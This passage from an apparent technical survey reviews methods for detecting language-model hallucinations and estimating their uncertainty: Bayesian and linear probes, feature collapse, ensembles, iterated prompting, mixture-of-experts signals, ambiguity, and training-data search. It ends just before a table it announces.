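In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) applied Bayesian regression directly to language models. For each layer, they fitted models that predict how each number in the hidden state will change from the previous layer's state. They fitted one set of models on questions the language model had answered correctly and another on questions it had answered incorrectly, then computed how likely the observed changes were under each set. A logistic regression chose among the 100 most informative of these values to predict whether the answer was right.

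They tested this on MMLU alongside three alternatives without a Bayesian step. One gave the logistic regression the raw hidden states, one used ordinary regression between layers, and one fitted a plain Gaussian to the change in each number and ignored the previous layer. The AUROCs below are for methods that read the answer token. Every row after the first combines the method's score with the model's highest answer probability, and the last three rows use the ratio of the two likelihoods.

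| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest answer probability alone | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| Raw hidden states | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.769 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.770 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.794 | 0.772 |
| Plain Gaussian | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.796 | 0.773 |

The paper emphasises that the Bayesian method beats the first row, but the alternatives beat that row by the same margin or slightly more. The gain must therefore come mainly from reading hidden states and training on correctness labels. On Llama, the scores of the four trained methods had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with one another. Weak answer probabilities, which reached only 0.65, also explain much of the large improvement on Qwen3-8B.

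The Bayesian step was unlikely to matter here. Dakhmouche and colleagues reduced each regression to 16 inputs and had almost 100,000 training questions, so the posterior must have been very narrow. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmark. A posterior over weights should help most when there are only a few hundred labels and the inputs are unfamiliar. The method also combines everything into one final score, so a user still could not tell a well-supported 0.77 from a poorly supported one.

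### When unfamiliar inputs produce familiar activations

All the methods above, except varying the language model, use the same hidden states as the detector. This makes them vulnerable to feature collapse, their main weakness, in which the network maps an unfamiliar input x to the same hidden state φ(x) as a familiar one. Because s², episteme and D² are each functions of φ(x) alone, they are then the same for both inputs, and fitting the probe more carefully cannot recover the difference.

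*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) traces it to the way classifiers learn. A network that only has to separate its training classes can discard whatever does not help with that, including the information that would mark an input as new. The effect can be drastic. van Amersfoort and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether a Gaussian process on their features could detect pictures of house numbers:

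| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC for detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Without constraint | 93.6% | 0.498 |
| With constraint | 95.7% | 0.959 |

The constraint requires distances between features to stay roughly proportional to distances between inputs:

A ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ B ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound, with A above zero, prevents different inputs from collapsing onto one another. The upper bound keeps small input changes from causing large jumps. The two networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. A second kind of Gaussian process did much better without the constraint, at 0.876, which suggests collapse is a matter of degree.

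A network can classify accurately without keeping different inputs apart in its features. In a small example in *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two networks both classified about 99% of points correctly, but only one kept the features of the two classes properly apart. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a more direct check, comparing the density scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the two ranges do not overlap, none of the unfamiliar inputs has collapsed onto a familiar one. The check covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input that the researcher included.

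These experiments used image classifiers and toy data, so it is unclear how much this affects hallucination detectors. A language model has to predict the next token in every kind of text, so it should be less prone to discard the difference between Portuguese and English than an animal classifier is to discard the features of house numbers. Subtler differences are more worrying, because the activations behind associated hallucinations already resemble those behind correct answers, and a familiarity score would probably not mark these hallucinations as unusual.

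Probe users usually cannot retrain the language model under a distance constraint. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) avoids retraining by judging whether a network's features are suitable from how strongly it maps inputs of one class to similar features. Users can also compare several layers, or measure distance with a separate text model, as Yax and colleagues did. The separate model also has blind spots, but they may differ from the language model's.

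Users can also cause collapse by reducing 4,096 numbers to the few directions in which the training data vary most. This makes a density easier to fit, but it discards the directions in which the training data hardly vary, and a new kind of input may differ in those.

### How much depends on the prior?

In a direction that the training data do not cover, the posterior is the same as the prior. The variance there is a choice made by whoever built the probe. For the Portuguese question, with its mean logit of 4 and a component of 5 along the uncovered direction, three choices give very different results:

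| Prior variance σ₀² | s² from the uncovered direction | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.53 |

The table keeps μ fixed and changes only the variance, which Kristiadi and colleagues describe as common practice with pretrained networks. They prove that confidence falls as the prior variance σ₀² rises, and returns to that of the ordinary classifier as σ₀² approaches zero. Making σ₀² very large doesn't solve the problem, because it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Tuning it on familiar answers helps only if the weights in uncovered directions are about as large as those in covered ones, which cannot be checked using those answers.

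The choice of σ₀² affects the ranking of inputs by s² less than it affects the probabilities. If uncovered directions contribute most of the variance, multiplying σ₀² by 100 multiplies every s² by about 100, so the ranking barely changes. Using s² to rank inputs by familiarity is therefore safer than trusting the softened probability.

Experiments with image classifiers suggest that the choice of measure and prior can matter even for ranking. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained Bayesian networks on 5,000 images and used them to detect images from four other datasets. For networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information had an average AUROC of 0.95, about the same as total entropy, while an ordinary network's entropy averaged 0.79. For photographs, they took the prior from a network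 pretrained on ImageNet. Mutual information then averaged only 0.69, while total entropy reached 0.91 and an ordinary network's entropy 0.90. One possible reason is that the prior kept the sampled networks so close to the pretrained weights that they rarely disagreed.

### Using the score and familiarity together

A detector can combine its hallucination score with a separate familiarity measure such as s² or D². To set a familiarity threshold, one can compute the measure on held-out answers from the detector's own dataset and call anything beyond the 95th percentile unfamiliar. This wrongly flags about 5% of familiar inputs. If one query in a hundred is unfamiliar and the threshold catches 80% of those, about one flag in seven is correct. A flag should therefore first trigger a check that takes little compute, such as sampling a few more answers.

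Familiarity here refers only to the detector's training data, not to what the language model has learned. An answer can resemble that data, receive a low score, and still be a confident error.

| | Familiar activations | Unfamiliar activations |
|---|---|---|
| **High hallucination score** | Withhold the answer or look for a source. Similar answers in the training data were often wrong. | Treat the answer as unchecked. The high score may be an artefact of extrapolation, so verify the answer some other way before rejecting it. |
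| **Low hallucination score** | Show the answer where an occasional confident error is tolerable. Check it against a source where the stakes are high. | Do not treat the low score as reassurance. Verify the answer, and label examples of this kind to retrain the detector. |

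## Which methods estimate what the model itself does not know?

A detector can classify a question as familiar even when the language model has no information about the answer. The model's output on a single prompt often doesn't show whether that information is missing. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, it may lack the information to choose between them, or both answers may be right. To tell these cases apart, researchers have compared the model with a larger one, given it hints, varied its weights and examined disagreement among its parts.

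### A larger model in place of the truth

Ahdritz and colleagues look for tokens on which a small model is uncertain and run the same text through a larger model. If the larger model is confident, they call the small model's uncertainty epistemic, because a better model could resolve it. If the larger model is also uncertain, they call the small model's uncertainty aleatoric. In the earlier example of Lake Vänern, a small model may be unsure of the country while a larger one puts nearly all its probability on Sweden.

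They then train a linear probe to predict this label from the small model's hidden state. The larger model is needed only to label the training data.

The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could do well just by estimating the small model's own entropy. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues trained each probe on tokens for which the small model's entropy lay in a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits. In the main test, they kept only tokens for which the larger model's entropy was either below about 0.2 bits or in that same band. They also matched the preceding tokens across the two classes, because any model tends to be uncertain after a full stop. Because a model would be confident about every word of an article it had memorised, they took the text from Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training data ended and from held-out parts of the Pile, a large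 text collection.

The table gives AUROCs for linear probes trained on Wikipedia text. The first column of results gives the AUROCs for the small model's entropy, without a probe.

| Small and larger model | Entropy alone, Wikipedia | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, European Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
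| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

A stronger baseline, which fine-tuned the small model's output layer to imitate the larger model, reached an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.75 on Wikipedia. The small model's hidden states therefore contain information about the larger model's confidence that its output does not show. The probes' AUROC fell by 5 to 20 points on other kinds of text, so Ahdritz and colleagues are generous when they write that the probes perform nearly as well there.

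The gap between the two classes also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. With the gap removed and the classes divided at 1 bit, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 85% to about 75%. In ordinary text, where the classes are unbalanced, the probes were usually right when they flagged a token, but they missed many tokens they should have flagged.

#### What the label leaves out

Models in the same family share their training data. If the larger model can recall a fact, the smaller one has probably seen it too, although the larger model may instead have inferred the answer from earlier parts of the article. The "epistemic" label therefore mostly marks facts that the smaller model saw but did not retain or cannot recall.

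When the shared data lacks a fact, such as the runner-up at the Tarnby allotment show, both models are uncertain, and a question about that fact gets the same label as a question with many right answers. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their second class a catch-all. A more capable larger model would reduce the problem, but it could not recall a result that nobody had published.

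The method can also wrongly label a token as knowable, either because the larger model has memorised a passage with many possible continuations or because the larger model is confidently wrong. It also misses false answers that the small model gives confidently, because it includes only tokens on which that model is uncertain.

### Giving the model a hint

Ahdritz and colleagues also tested a method that requires no training and no larger model. It has three steps:

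1. Take the small model's most likely next tokens.
2. For each candidate, build a prompt from the original text, the candidate, a marker that separates documents, and the original text again.
3. Measure the entropy of the model's next prediction for each prompt, and keep the lowest value.

The idea is that a model missing a fact will use the hint as new information and copy it. A model that has learned that many continuations are possible should change its prediction less when the hint is one of them.

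They first tested whether a language model can learn this behaviour by training one with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions with one-bit answers. Some questions had a random answer that stayed fixed throughout training, while others received a new random answer each time they appeared. A bit at the start of each question marked its type. The model learned to copy a hint for the first type, even when the hint was wrong, and to ignore it for the second.

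Natural language has no such marker, and the results were weaker. With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the method predicted the larger model's confidence with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. With LLaMA 30B and 65B as the pair, the AUROC was 0.61. On Pythia models it was 0.53 to 0.54, no better than entropy. Removing the separator between documents reduced a LLaMA score from 0.68 to 0.56, so the method depends on prompt details that have little to do with knowledge.

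#### A lower bound from repeated answers

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to obtain a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty. Its method, iterated prompting, consists of asking the model a question, adding its answer to the prompt and asking again.

Let Y₁ be the first answer and Y₂ the second. The model's behaviour defines a joint distribution Q over the pair. The method assumes that hearing one answer does not change which answers are right. The true distribution of the pair is then a product, P(Y₁)P(Y₂). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, splits into three parts:

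KL(Q ‖ P × P) = I(Y₁ ; Y₂) + KL(Q₁ ‖ P) + KL(Q₂ ‖ P)

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the model's distributions for the first and second answers taken separately. Computing the last two terms requires the true distribution P, but neither term can be negative. The total divergence is therefore at least as large as the mutual information I(Y₁ ; Y₂), which depends only on the model's answers.

Suppose a model gives two answers, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each. It is guessing, so when the prompt mentions one of them, it repeats that answer with a probability of 0.9. The pairs AA and BB then have a probability of 0.45 each, and AB and BA have 0.05 each. Independent answers would give every pair 0.25. The mutual information is

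0.9 log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

Now suppose the question asks for a princess in the film *Frozen*, so Elsa and Anna are both right. If the model still gives each name a probability of 0.5 after seeing either one, the mutual information is zero. The entropy of the first answer is 1 bit in both cases, so they differ only in whether the hint changes the model's probabilities.

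A lower bound of zero does not show that the model's answer is correct. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia whatever the prompt contains also has zero mutual information. Like semantic entropy, the method therefore misses stable, confident errors.

The independence assumption can fail too. If the prompt contains "Vienna", a model asked for a town on the Danube may answer "Budapest" because it treats the question as a request for another example. The two answers then depend on each other even though the model has all the relevant facts.

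Models also sometimes follow a hint that contradicts what they have learned. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) used a language model to rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible falsehoods. With these passages in the prompt, three open models often gave consistently wrong answers, including to some questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage. A whole passage is a stronger hint than a single repeated answer, but the result shows that a model that follows a hint does not always lack the relevant knowledge.

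*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) counts iterated prompting among the methods with strong results on questions with one right answer. The evidence is less favourable for ambiguous questions, where separating the two kinds of uncertainty matters most. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested a mutual-information score meant to account for ambiguity, and it performed very poorly, especially on the AmbigQA set of ambiguous questions.

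### Varying the weights, or the whole model

Bayesian methods can also estimate uncertainty in the language model's own weights rather than a probe's. Computing a full posterior over the model's weights is impractical, and Ahdritz and colleagues note that even ensembles have proven difficult to scale to large language models.

A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so ten copies need 140 gigabytes and ten times the computation per answer. Low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, reduce the memory needed. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 adds 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the matrix's size. However, each of the ten adapters still requires its own pass through the model.

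Adapters also share pretrained weights, so their disagreement mainly reflects what the fine-tuning data did not determine. They may all inherit a false association from pretraining. Every adapter in an ensemble could then give the same wrong answer, such as that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

An epistemic neural network, or epinet, avoids repeated passes through the large model by adding a small network that receives the large model's final hidden state and a random index. The large model runs once, the small network runs with many different indices, and the variation in its predictions serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues report that researchers have mostly tested epinets on simple classification tasks, with models of at most 100 million parameters and data similar to the training data. Attempts in other settings had limited success. Epinets need little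 extra compute, but it is less clear how much they help with today's language models.

#### Stability of a whole answer

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Confidence*, measure how stable an answer is across several stochastic forward passes, which are runs of the model that include random variation. They combine this measure, Answer-level Intrinsic Cognition (AIC), with the usual output uncertainty, aiming to catch answers that the model gives with high probability even though they lie outside what it has learned.

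Across three question-answering benchmarks and models of various sizes, the combined score consistently outperformed scores based on output uncertainty alone. The gains were larger on hallucinations that researchers had constructed to be difficult. This suggests that some confident errors are less stable than confident correct answers. But an error based on a strong association can be both confident and stable, and neither part of the score would then flag it.

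#### Disagreement with other models

Different language models can also serve as an ensemble. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats disagreement between models as epistemic uncertainty and adds it to an aleatoric score for one model's answers. The paper pools several datasets and groups the answers by aleatoric score. Among answers with low scores, the wrong ones had higher cross-model disagreement than the right ones. The difference remained significant in the lowest 5% of scores, where the answering model seemed most certain.

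Comparing a model's answers with those of other models therefore helps detect some errors that the first model makes consistently. Adding disagreement between models improved detection greatly on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts and models tend to be overconfident. The difference was smaller among answers with high aleatoric scores, where models tended to disagree about right and wrong answers alike.

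This method also depends on the models making different mistakes. If an error comes from a misconception that is common on the web, the models may all have learned it. If only one model can produce the correct answer, the method flags that answer because the other models disagree with it.

### Experts inside one model

Mixture-of-experts language models already contain networks that can be compared during a single pass. Each expert layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The layer then adds the selected experts' outputs, weighted by the router.

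Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, use this structure in a detector called InnerExpert. One of its signals is the entropy of the router's probabilities, which is high when no expert is a clear choice. Another measures how similar the selected experts' outputs are:

similarity = sum over i and j of gᵢ gⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. For two experts with weights of 0.5, the similarity is 1 if their outputs are identical and 0.5 if their outputs are at right angles. Other signals describe how evenly the model has used its experts so far in the answer.

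InnerExpert combines these with standard scores from hidden states and attention. A small classifier then scores each token, and the highest token score becomes the answer's score.

The training data came from the 2024 and 2025 questions in RealTimeQA, a series of questions about current events. For each question, the model wrote one answer with supporting evidence in the prompt and one without. Another language model marked the unsupported parts. Fonseca and colleagues tested the classifier on 365 questions from the first half of 2026 and on 200 questions from each of four other datasets. The table gives average AUROCs for whole answers.

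| Score | OLMoE-1B-7B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| Router entropy alone | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Expert similarity alone | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.770 | 0.584 |
| HaluNet, a trained detector without expert signals | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| InnerExpert, best classifier type | 0.882 | 0.912 |

InnerExpert had the highest averages, but its lead over HaluNet was only 0.01 to 0.03. Unlike HaluNet, it can locate an error within an answer, although its AUROC for single tokens was lower, at 0.74 to 0.75. Generation with InnerExpert took about three times as long as usual, mostly because of signal extraction, while memory use rose by only 3%.

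Some of these scores are hard to interpret because the model answered some questions with evidence in the prompt and others without it. A model hallucinates less when the prompt contains the answer, so a classifier could do well on RealTimeQA partly by detecting whether evidence was present. This cannot explain the whole result, because three of the test datasets contained no evidence and the AUROCs on them were still 0.83 to 0.97.

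#### Is expert disagreement epistemic?

The individual signals provide little evidence that experts act as an ensemble. Each member of an ordinary ensemble makes its own prediction of the answer, whereas experts contribute different parts to one output, and training encourages them to specialise. Two experts can therefore produce very different vectors for a fact that the model recalls perfectly.

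The direction of the signals also changed between models. Router entropy had an AUROC of 0.327 on Gemma, so wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than right ones, the opposite of what we would expect if entropy measured missing knowledge. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical link between disagreement and error does not hold for language models. They treat the signals as empirical proxies, citing earlier work in which expert disagreement captured epistemic uncertainty in image segmentation.

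The classifier learns from labels that mark unsupported text, so its final score estimates the risk of error from any cause. It may detect hallucinations well without measuring epistemic uncertainty.

### Using uncertainty to choose which tokens to probe

Zhou and colleagues also use estimates of both kinds of uncertainty as a step towards detecting errors. Their estimates come from the logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into probabilities for the next token. They treat the K highest logits, a₁ to a_K, as amounts of evidence for the corresponding tokens. With a₀ as their sum, the estimates are

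aleatoric = −sum over k of (aₖ/a₀) [ψ(aₖ + 1) − ψ(a₀ + 1)]

epistemic = K / sum over k of (aₖ + 1)

The digamma function ψ behaves roughly like a logarithm for large values. The aleatoric score is high when the evidence is spread over several tokens, and the epistemic score is high when there is little evidence in total.

Both estimates take little compute because they need only one pass, but treating logits as evidence is questionable. If the two highest logits are 10 and 8 and K = 2, the epistemic score is 2/(11 + 9) = 0.10. Adding 10 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged but lowers the score to 2/(21 + 19) = 0.05. The ordinary training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not require the overall level of the logits to reflect how much the model has learned.

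The score can also fall when the model repeats a false claim from the prompt. Without any context, Qwen2.5-7B named Joe Biden as president of the United States, which was outdated but correct when the model was trained. When the prompt included the claim that a fictitious "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model named him instead, with higher logits, which the formula counts as more evidence.

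Zhou and colleagues therefore add a probe. They use the estimates to find the most uncertain tokens in an answer, combine the hidden states of those tokens and train the probe on them to predict whether the answer is reliable. These probes consistently predicted reliability better than the uncertainty scores did. This use demands less of the estimates, because a token can be informative even if its score does not correctly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The approach also fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that the choice of token strongly affects what a probe can detect.

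### Questions with several right answers

A method meant to detect missing knowledge should give a low score to a model that has learned all the right answers to a question. Testing this requires questions whose right answers are known. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to build a set of such questions from Wikidata. One kind of prompt asked which country Stockholm is in, and the reverse kind asked for a place in Sweden, a question with many right answers. They could not make the set varied enough, and the models often did not respond as expected.

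Tomov and colleagues later built two datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, in which each question has a distribution over right answers. They define a model's total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between this true distribution p* and the model's distribution p, which splits into

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The entropy H(p*) is the aleatoric part, and the KL divergence is the epistemic part. The KL divergence measures how far the model is from the truth, while the mutual information in an ensemble measures how much plausible models disagree.

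#### Why one right answer makes the problem easier

If only one answer is right, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part is −log p(right answer). High entropy in the model's output then guarantees a large epistemic part, because when probability is spread widely, the right answer cannot have much of it. For example, if there are two possible answers and the entropy is 1 bit, each has a probability of 0.5, so the epistemic part is also 1 bit.

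Low entropy provides a weaker guarantee, because the model may have assigned high probability to a wrong answer, as it does in the high-certainty errors. But if the model's average loss is small, such errors must be rare. Tomov and colleagues prove both results, which explain why entropy works fairly well on ordinary trivia benchmarks.

The guarantees no longer hold when a question can have several right answers. Suppose a model gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. The epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution is the same, but −log₂ 0.33, or about 1.6 bits, if Anna is the only right answer. The model's output is identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only this output can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove that the same problem exists for every possible output distribution.

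Ensembles can also fail. If half of the members are certain of Elsa and the other half are certain of Anna, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. But if both answers are equally likely in the true distribution, the ensemble's average matches it exactly, so the epistemic part is zero. One could still defend mutual information because every member is wrong about the distribution and the high score correctly reflects their disagreement. The example shows that disagreement and distance from the truth are different quantities, and a user has to decide which one matters.

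The first proof does not cover iterated prompting, because that method also uses the model's answers after a hint. Iterated prompting can separate cases with identical initial outputs, as in the worked example, but only if its assumption about hints holds.

#### How the methods performed

Tomov and colleagues found that the performance of existing methods fell to nearly random on the new datasets. This is strong evidence against interpreting the methods' scores as distance from p*, but the evidence depends on how the datasets define p*.

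The probabilities come from how often each answer occurs together with the relevant facts in text. For the *Frozen* question, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. Now consider a model that answers Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time. It is always right, but its KL divergence from the dataset's distribution is

0.67 log₂(0.67/0.99) + 0.33 log₂(0.33/0.01) ≈ 1.3 bits

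By this measure the model has considerable epistemic uncertainty, although a user who wanted the name of one princess would have no reason to reject its answers. A method may therefore detect false answers better than its poor performance on these datasets suggests. Still, the results show that scores that seem to measure missing knowledge on trivia may not do so elsewhere.

#### Ambiguity can lower a score too

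Tomov and colleagues consider only questions that remain open after clarification. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that when a question has several valid answers, uncertainty scores for correct responses rise and overlap more with those for wrong ones. But when a question is underspecified, a model often chooses one interpretation and answers confidently. Its uncertainty scores are then lower than for wrong answers, so they don't indicate that the question needs clarification.

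Changing a single threshold cannot correct both problems. Asking models to state their confidence in words worked better for some of them on underspecified questions, perhaps because they could then identify the missing detail.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring this kind of ambiguity without generating any answers. For "Who won the championship in 2024?", the method estimates uncertainty from the possible clarifications, such as which sport the user means. Answers can be misleading because they also depend on the model's knowledge. A model that has learned only one champion may give the same name for every sport, which hides the ambiguity, while one that guesses a different name each time makes the question look more ambiguous than it is. The paper reports that the new method detects ambiguity better and takes much less computation.

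However, a question can have several right answers but only one interpretation. "Name a town on the Danube" is clear, so a method that counts interpretations should find little ambiguity in it, even though many answers are right.

Another option is to combine an ordinary uncertainty score with a separate classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* finds that this improves error prediction, even for models fine-tuned to represent several plausible answers. The classifier's predictions often worked as well as the true ambiguity labels or better. Combining several uncertainty scores was not enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

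### Comparing what the methods can separate

None of these methods directly shows whether a fact was missing from the training data or the model failed to recall it. Either problem can make a model uncertain, suggestible or unstable. The larger-model comparison comes closest when both models share their training data, but it groups missing facts with questions that have several right answers. The trained detectors, like any other probe, can also fail on unfamiliar inputs.

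| Method | What varies | Cost for each question | Which cases it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on a larger model's confidence | Model size, during training only | One pass and a small probe | Facts the larger model can recall from continuations that are open to both models |
| Iterated prompting | The prompt | At least one further prompt for each answer tested | Guesses from several right answers, if only a model without the fact follows the hint |
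| Bayesian or ensembled fine-tuning | The weights | Usually one pass for each version; less for an epinet | Questions that training left open from those on which all versions agree |
| AIC | Random variation between passes | Several passes | Confident but unstable answers from stable ones |
| Cross-model disagreement | The language model | Answers from other models | One model's confident errors from correct answers, if the other models do not share the error |
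| InnerExpert | The experts within one model | About three times ordinary generation | Wrong from right answers, without the reason |
| Probe on uncertain tokens | The tokens that the probe reads | One pass and a small probe | Reliable from unreliable answers, without the reason |
| Interpretation-based estimate | The meaning given to the question | Generating clarifications, but no answers | Underspecified from clear questions |

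## Can one tell whether the model was ever trained on a fact?

Training data affects a model's activations only through the weights. If an article about the Velden footbridge left no lasting trace in the weights, a question about the bridge produces practically the same activations as it would if the model had never been trained on the article. A probe on those activations therefore can't be used to determine whether the model was trained on it, however many labeled examples the probe is given.

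Activations are also ambiguous when training did leave a trace. Questions about the runner-up at the Tarnby allotment show (an unseen fact) and the designer of the footbridge (seen in training but not recalled) can both produce weak recall, in which little information about the answer reaches the last token. But an unseen fact about a familiar subject can produce activations much like those behind a correct answer. If the training data describe an actor's career at length but never mention her husband, a model asked for his name may retrieve that of a frequent co-star.

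The training data may also contain the false answer. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by sorting errors into three types: incorrect recollection of the training data, incorrect information in the data, and fabrication. One has to look at the data to assign an error to one of these types with any confidence.

### Searching the training data

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched the public training text of RedPajama-INCITE, a family of open models. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a computer can find them in about 41 steps by repeatedly halving the search range.

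For each question, they counted how often its n-grams (sequences of n tokens) occur in the training text, for n from 1 to 5, and averaged the counts. They did the same for one- and two-token sequences in the model's answer, and also counted the whole answer. One sample question is which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, published on Feb 21, 1848. The sequence "21, 1848" occurs about 4,600 times and "Manifesto" about 1.6 million times. The most common sequences therefore largely determine the average, which contains little information about whether any document names Marx and Engels.

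On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where the 7B model answers from memory, the counts for the question predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On CoQA, where the model copies answers from a supplied passage, they had no measurable relationship with correctness. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens was the best single predictor on all three datasets. Counts for the answer were harder to interpret, because very frequent answers were often wrong.

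Zhang and colleagues then trained small decision trees on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives accuracies, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Threshold on log-probability | Tree, log-probability only | Tree with counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 | 0.588 | 0.727 |
| CoQA | 0.697 | 0.712 | 0.728 |

On NQ-Open, the tree with counts beat a simple threshold by about 8 points. Its gain over the tree without counts was larger because that tree did worse than the threshold. The accuracies also varied by 6 to 13 points between runs. The last column includes the log-probability of the question as well as the counts, so the counts may not account for all of the improvement. In one tree, the counts helped isolate a group of 57 wrong answers, and in the examples shown from this group, the model had output "Q:" instead of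 an answer. Catching such failures is useful, but it is unrelated to whether the model was trained on the fact.

#### What exact matching misses

An exact search finds only the wording it looks for. A search for "Ilse Marrow designed" would miss a document that calls the Velden footbridge "the work of the architect Ilse Marrow". Even ordinary phrases are often absent. In the NQ-Open questions, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences do not occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens, including "asked king to send him". The index also omits the books in RedPajama for copyright reasons.

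Searching for passages that mention both the subject and the answer would come closer to finding the fact, but it can produce false matches. Barack Obama and Chicago appear together in many documents, but those documents may not state that he was born there. A person or another language model has to read the passages to check whether they state the fact.

Such searches are at least becoming practical. *QuCo-RAG* (2025), which uses statistics from the training text to decide when a model should look up a source, lists several tools for them. Among these, Infini-gram counts phrases in trillions of tokens within milliseconds, and OLMoTrace links a model's output to verbatim matches in its training documents.

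### Popularity and release date

When the training data are closed, researchers often use a subject's popularity as a substitute for checking the data. Kandpal and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that models answer less accurately when the training data rarely mention the people or things in a question.

Low popularity is weak evidence that a fact is missing from the model, though. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from unpopular pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. It could directly recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from unpopular pages and 84.6% of those from popular ones. For this model, low popularity mainly indicates that recall is more likely to fail.

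The encoding test does not measure exposure either. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1B model to 23% in the 27B model. Wikipedia was probably in the training data of both, so most of the 1B model's failures likely reflect how much it could retain.

Release dates are better evidence that a model was not trained on a fact, since it cannot have trained on the result of a match played after its data were collected. But a film's director may be public knowledge years before the film's release, and a new song may share its title with an old one, as in the test by Ferrando and colleagues. Developers can also add newer data in later training without changing the published cutoff date. An early date is even weaker evidence that a model was trained on a fact. The Tarnby results from 2011, for example, predate every current model but never reached the web.

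### What facts seen once can predict

One can also use counts to estimate how many facts a model has never seen, without identifying them. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation from the same source will be new. If a fifth of the birthday notices in a newspaper archive are about people who have no other notice there, roughly a fifth of further notices from the same source should be about people who are not in the archive.

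Kalai and Vempala applied this idea to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". They define the singleton rate as

sr = (questions answered exactly once in the training data) / N

where N is the number of training examples. The denominator counts examples, not people. If four examples give Einstein's birthday and one gives a stranger's, the rate is 1/5, although half of the people appear only once. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

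err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, based on the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. If these responses make up 60% of the model's output but 58% of the true distribution, δ is 0.02.

The table shows the bound for a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0.

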